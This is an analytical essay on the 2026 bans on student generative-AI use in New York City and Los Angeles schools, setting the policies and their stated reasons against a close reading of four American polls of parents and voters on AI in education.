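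New York City set out its new policy in *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). For the 2026–27 school year, nearly 600,000 children, from classes for two-year-olds up to eighth grade, may not use generative AI in school. Up to 50,000 high school students can try five approved tools under a teacher's supervision, and all high school students will get two 45-minute lessons a year about AI. The city bans companion chatbots for all ages. Students with disabilities, English learners and students in career programmes have exemptions, and teachers may still plan lessons with AI.

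Mamdani and Samuels gave their reasons at a press conference (NYC Mayor's Office, *Transcript*, 2026). Both argued that children learn by struggling with hard problems alongside teachers and classmates. Mamdani also objected to companies profiting from students and mining their data, and said he had "yet to see a study" showing benefits for younger students, apart from research sponsored by AI companies. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) describes the research as mixed, with some studies finding that AI tutors improve learning and others linking AI-assisted essays to weaker critical thinking. The article doesn't give the students' ages, so it doesn't show whether Mamdani is right about younger students.

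Hidalgo (2026), in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?*, credits parents with forcing the change and writes that the March guidelines restricted nothing. This is slightly overstated, because Samuels said the rule against teachers grading with AI dated from March. For students, though, the policy had mostly left the choice to teachers, and six months later it ruled out AI below high school.

### Los Angeles: a surprise for the school board

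The Los Angeles campaign initially focused on screen use. Education Week reports that parents, teachers and students had pressed for less passive use of technology for more than a year before the school board voted on screen time in April 2026. The board passed the resolution 6–0 with one recusal, according to Washington Examiner's *Los Angeles schools take the lead in issuing classroom screen time limits* (2026), and approved detailed limits in June.

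The Los Angeles Unified School District has about 378,000 students. A district spokesperson told K-12 Dive that those aged 13 and over could use approved AI tools once they had completed lessons in digital citizenship. Then, on 2 September, officials told the first meeting of a board committee on AI that no student could use generative AI on district devices. Dale (2026), in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, reported that software now blocked it on student laptops and tablets.

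According to *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026), administrators adopted the moratorium on their own authority, in the spirit of the June vote on screens. Board member Kelly Gonez had thought the previous year's policy still applied. Another member, Nick Melvoin, did not object to the moratorium but was uncomfortable that it had not come from the board. Parents from the group Schools Beyond Screens had come to demand a moratorium and learned that the district already had one. One parent began to ask for it, then stopped and thanked the district instead.

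The district justified the moratorium by saying it needed time to review classroom use and safeguards. The committee is due to make recommendations by the end of the school year. Local campaigners went further, arguing that nobody had yet shown the technology to be safe or to improve learning. The moratorium is weak evidence of what Los Angeles voters wanted, because the elected board never voted on it.

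### How the grounds had changed since January 2023

When New York City blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, officials cited harm to learning and doubts about the safety and accuracy of its answers. Concern about learning was still central in 2026, but many parents were now objecting to products that schools had supplied rather than a website that students had found for themselves.

Lincoln Restler, a New York council member, said at the press conference that dozens of parents had complained about children "talking into AI programs to learn how to read". The city's policy discontinues more than 38 previously allowed programs, including the reading tutor Amira, or turns off their AI features. A parent could accept a teenager using ChatGPT for homework and still not want software to teach a six-year-old to read.

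Cheating dominated much of the early online discussion, but it came up at the press conference only when a reporter asked about it. Samuels replied that schools had been dealing with it for years and would keep supporting teachers. The moratorium can do little about essays students generate on computers at home. The Los Angeles rule has a similar gap, since it covers district devices and the district had no policy yet for devices that students own.

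Screen time, the youngest children and the motives of technology companies were more prominent in the 2026 dispute than in the official reasons for the 2023 block. Many of the negative tweets about that block probably came from people who thought it short-sighted, while some critics of the 2026 policy thought it too weak. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher in New York, told Mills Rodrigo that the policy should include high school students because chatbots could endanger their mental health.

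Others worried about losing useful tools. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's public schools, told Axios that technology could help students with special needs and those learning English. LAist's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) found mixed reactions among education experts and students in October.

The campaign was also spreading. Chicago school board candidates were signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium, and Fairplay, an American children's advocacy group, called on schools everywhere to stop using generative AI until someone proved it safe and effective.

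A ban may be hard to carry out. Klein (2026) points out in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that companies are building AI into many of the digital tools that students use. In November, Google announced that schools could use its search engine only if they opted in to AI. Yu (2026) reports in *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* that Los Angeles was reviewing the announcement. Such decisions by suppliers can restart the argument even if parents' views have not changed.

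### Four American polls

News reports often presented the bans as a sign of rising concern. States Newsroom's *The largest US school districts restrict student AI use* (2026), for example, described anxiety about AI's effect on learning as intensifying.

Only one of the four main polls of parents and voters came with a claim about change. In August, Gardenswartz (2026) reported in *Poll* that a growing majority of American voters were concerned about AI's effect on learning. The word "growing" indicates the direction of the change but not its size.

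The other three polls surveyed parents, and their main results show opinion at one point in time, not a trend. In August, Child Trends, an American research organisation, published *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI* (Holquist, 2026), an analysis of a national survey of parents with children in middle or high school. Of these parents, 34.0% expected AI to help the quality of their child's education in the long run, 36.2% expected it to do harm, and 17.4% did not yet know. The most common top concern was cheating and plagiarism, which the mayor of New York had not mentioned in his speech.

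The National Parents Union, an advocacy group, commissioned two national polls of about 1,530 parents each from Echelon Insights, one in May and one from 7 to 11 September. According to the group's *Where parents actually stand on AI* (2026), 46% of parents said AI helps and 41% said it hurts.

That lead is close to what chance could produce. For two answers to the same question in a random sample of n people, the margin of error on the gap between them is about

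1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n).

Neither poll shows a clear majority or a clear lead. In the poll with a sample of 1,530, the shares were 46% and 41%. That gap is about five percentage points, or four by the group's own net rating, and its margin of error is 4.7 points. In the Child Trends survey, harm led by 2.2 points, which would be within the margin of error for any random sample smaller than about 5,600 parents.

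Morning Consult, a polling company, surveyed 1,029 parents of school-age children online in July for IBM, which sells AI products. In Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026), a summary point says that only 16% of parents thought schools were adapting well to AI. The question asked parents to rate the education system's ability to adapt to advances in AI and related technologies:

| Answer | Parents |
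|---|---|
| Very strong – schools are adapting well | 16% |
| Somewhat strong – some progress, but gaps remain | 41% |
| Somewhat weak – schools are falling behind | 33% |
| Very weak – schools are not keeping up at all | 9% |

The 16% is the share who chose the best of four ratings. Altogether, 57% chose one of the two favourable ratings. The question also doesn't separate parents who want more AI from those who want less, since a parent might think a school that quickly bans chatbots has adapted very well.

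All four polls are American. HEPI and YouGov surveyed students and teachers in Britain, so their results can't show whether British parents are divided in the same way.

### How the wording changes the answer

The share of parents who seem to oppose AI in schools ranges from about an eighth to almost three-quarters, depending on the question:

| What parents supported or agreed with | Share | Survey |
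|---|---|---|
| Schools should stay away from AI altogether | About 1 in 8 | National Parents Union, May |
| Schools should not teach responsible AI use at all | 13.5% | Holquist, published in August |
| AI does not belong in K–12 education "at this time" | 28% | Morning Consult, July |
| Ban students from using AI chatbots during the school day | 71% | National Parents Union, September |

Few parents support the complete and apparently permanent refusal described in the first two questions. The phrase "at this time" makes the answer easier to choose because parents can change their minds later. The 71% figure concerns a ban on one kind of software during school hours, which a parent can support while wanting children to learn about AI. The Child Trends survey also left out parents of younger children, who may be more reluctant.

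The National Parents Union uses its polls to argue that parents don't want bans, citing the 1% who want no screen time for learning. But that question was about screens in general. The 71% support for a school-day ban on chatbots is much better evidence about AI, and it counts against the union's argument. Campaigners for New York's moratorium could cite the same September poll with at least as much justification.

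Some survey questions also make it easier than others to avoid taking a side. In the National Parents Union poll, 13% of parents said neither that AI helps nor that it hurts, compared with about 30% in the Child Trends survey. Among parents who did take a side, 53% were favourable in the National Parents Union poll and 48% in the Child Trends survey, a gap of about five points, compared with 12 points between the headline figures of 46% and 34%. The remaining gap may be because Child Trends asked specifically about the quality of a child's education.

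Measured support for AI lessons also depends on how the question is asked. In September, 77% of parents told the National Parents Union that schools should teach students to use AI effectively, but in Morning Consult's survey only 40% wanted a required or optional AI literacy course. The National Parents Union let parents support as many policies as they liked, while Morning Consult made them choose one of four answers. Another 32% in Morning Consult's survey chose the answer that AI can be a useful classroom tool without needing its own class, so 72% accepted AI in school in some form, which is close to the 77%.

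### Wanting lessons about AI while fearing its effects

Most parents want schools to teach about AI, and many fear that AI will harm learning. To some extent, these must be the same parents. In the Child Trends survey, 36.2% expected AI to harm their child's education, but only 13.5% wanted schools not to teach responsible use at all. Even if every parent in the 13.5% also expected harm, that would leave

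36.2 − 13.5 = 22.7%

of all parents who expected harm and did not rule out lessons. That is at least 63% of those who expected harm.

Their position is reasonable because learning about AI is different from using it to learn other subjects. A parent who thinks chatbots are dangerous has especially good reason to want safety lessons, just as a parent who worries about drowning may insist on swimming lessons. So the 85% of parents who told the National Parents Union that schools should teach AI safety did not necessarily approve of AI, and many may have wanted protection from it.

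Parents can also want schools both to restrict AI and to teach students how to use it. If 71% support a school-day chatbot ban and 77% support teaching students to use AI well, at least 48% must support both (71 + 77 − 100).

New York's policy is meant to combine the two by age. Mamdani compared AI to a stove, which is unsafe for a six-year-old but which a sixteen-year-old should learn to use. However, the policy requires only 90 minutes of lessons a year in high school, and the announcement describes none for younger children. Parents who want schools to teach AI safety might reasonably consider that too little.

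### A new wave, or an old ambivalence?

One reading is that events set off a new wave of concern in 2026. The timing in New York fits this, since opponents delivered a petition within a month of the draft guidance and most of the City Council supported a pause by June. Kyle DeAngelis, a teacher in the coalition, told Mills Rodrigo that the speed of the movement had surprised him. Opposition to data centres was also growing, so some of the anger at AI in schools may have come from a wider dislike of the technology.

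Surveys of young people give this reading some support. American students became more worried about critical thinking during 2025, and young Americans became less excited about AI between 2025 and 2026. The report of growing concern among voters is consistent with these changes. Parents' views may have changed in the same way, but their polls can't show this without earlier results for the same question.

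Alternatively, parents may have been ambivalent for some time, and organised groups made one side of that ambivalence visible. This is consistent with the near-even splits on whether AI helps or harms, and with the small share who wanted schools to avoid AI altogether in May, when the New York campaign was well under way. The petition's 2,200 signatures, about one for every 400 students in the city's schools, show that opponents were organised but are weak evidence of what the average parent thought.

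Local organisation also explains better than national opinion why New York and Los Angeles acted. Most American districts had not banned AI, although parents across the country were presumably reading much of the same news. New York had a coalition with a specific demand and a mayor who controlled the schools. In Los Angeles, campaigners had already won limits on screens, and administrators extended the principle to AI without waiting for a vote. Both moratoriums might have happened even if national opinion had not changed.

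The two readings are partly compatible. The draft guidance and the reading software gave parents a specific grievance, and growing concern about learning probably made it easier for campaigners to recruit them. There is strong evidence of a new wave of political activity, but much weaker evidence that parents themselves had changed their minds.

Repeating the Child Trends question in August 2027, with the same wording and a similar sample, would be a better test of parents' opinion than counting new bans. By then, New York's coalition of parents, educators and officials should have studied the moratorium, and the Los Angeles committee is due to have made recommendations. If answers were still about evenly balanced between help and harm after a year of disputes, that would suggest parents had remained ambivalent. A clear and lasting shift toward harm would suggest that the events of 2026 had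 changed opinion as well as policy.
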